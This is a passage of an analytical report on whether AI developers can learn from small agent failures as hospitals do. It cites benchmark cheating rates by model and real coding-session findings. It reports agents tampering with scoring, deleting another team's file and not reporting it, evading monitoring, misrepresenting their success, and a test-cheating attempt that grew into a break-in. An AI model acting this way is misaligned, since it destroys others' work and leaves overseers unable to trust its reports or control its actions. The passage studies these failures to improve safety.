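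The hospital figures are weak evidence for any particular number of years. They come from one organization's report about itself, with no comparison group, and AI developers have no agreed measure equivalent to a hospital's count of injuries. Some changes also happen much faster, as when OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule within weeks of the incident. It will take longer to learn whether an engineer will use the rule at three in the morning, on a run her managers are eager to finish.

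Adopting safety practices too quickly is also risky, because practices copied from aviation may not suit research, where people are often trying something for the first time. Staff who see a checklist as pointless will fill it in without thinking, and may then treat other rules the same way. Developers would do better to start with a few practices they can test, such as drills in which somebody triggers a realistic alert and sees whether anyone stops the run.

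### Whether small failures predict large ones

AI developers have plenty of small failures to study. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

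The tracker's own figures and those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, show an enormous range:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
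| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the first two means little, but chance can't explain the difference between the first and the last. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a developer that runs agents 20,000 times would have about 160 runs with cheating.

Serious misbehaviour also occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. Because these failures are so common, developers can test changes quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves a 2% rate, a developer would need about 2,300 sessions with the change and 2,300 without it. Hospitals need millions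 of patient days to detect much smaller reductions in serious harm.

This is useful for preventing disasters only if small failures are related to large ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that they are. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for that view, because it began as an attempt to cheat on a test and grew into a break-in. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had sometimes rewarded it. InternetUA also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

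But a low rate of small failures can be falsely reassuring, as falling injury rates were at BP before the Texas City explosion. The July attack required hundreds of agents communicating with each other, a shared service with unknown flaws, and unmonitored tests. Measuring how single agents behave on ordinary tasks would miss most of these conditions. The rate could also fall because a model has become better at hiding its cheating.

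How much damage a model could do depends on its abilities as well as on how often it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but OpenAI says that Astra-class models may have critical hacking abilities, so one lapse by such a model could do more harm than thousands of lapses by a weaker one.

Researchers could check whether models that cheat more in tests later cause more serious incidents. They would need to account for how widely people used each model and how willing its developer was to disclose incidents. Otherwise, the most popular models and the most candid companies would look the most dangerous. Detailed investigations might give an answer sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it and judge whether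 the developer's remedy addresses that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the developer may release its next model before the investigation ends.
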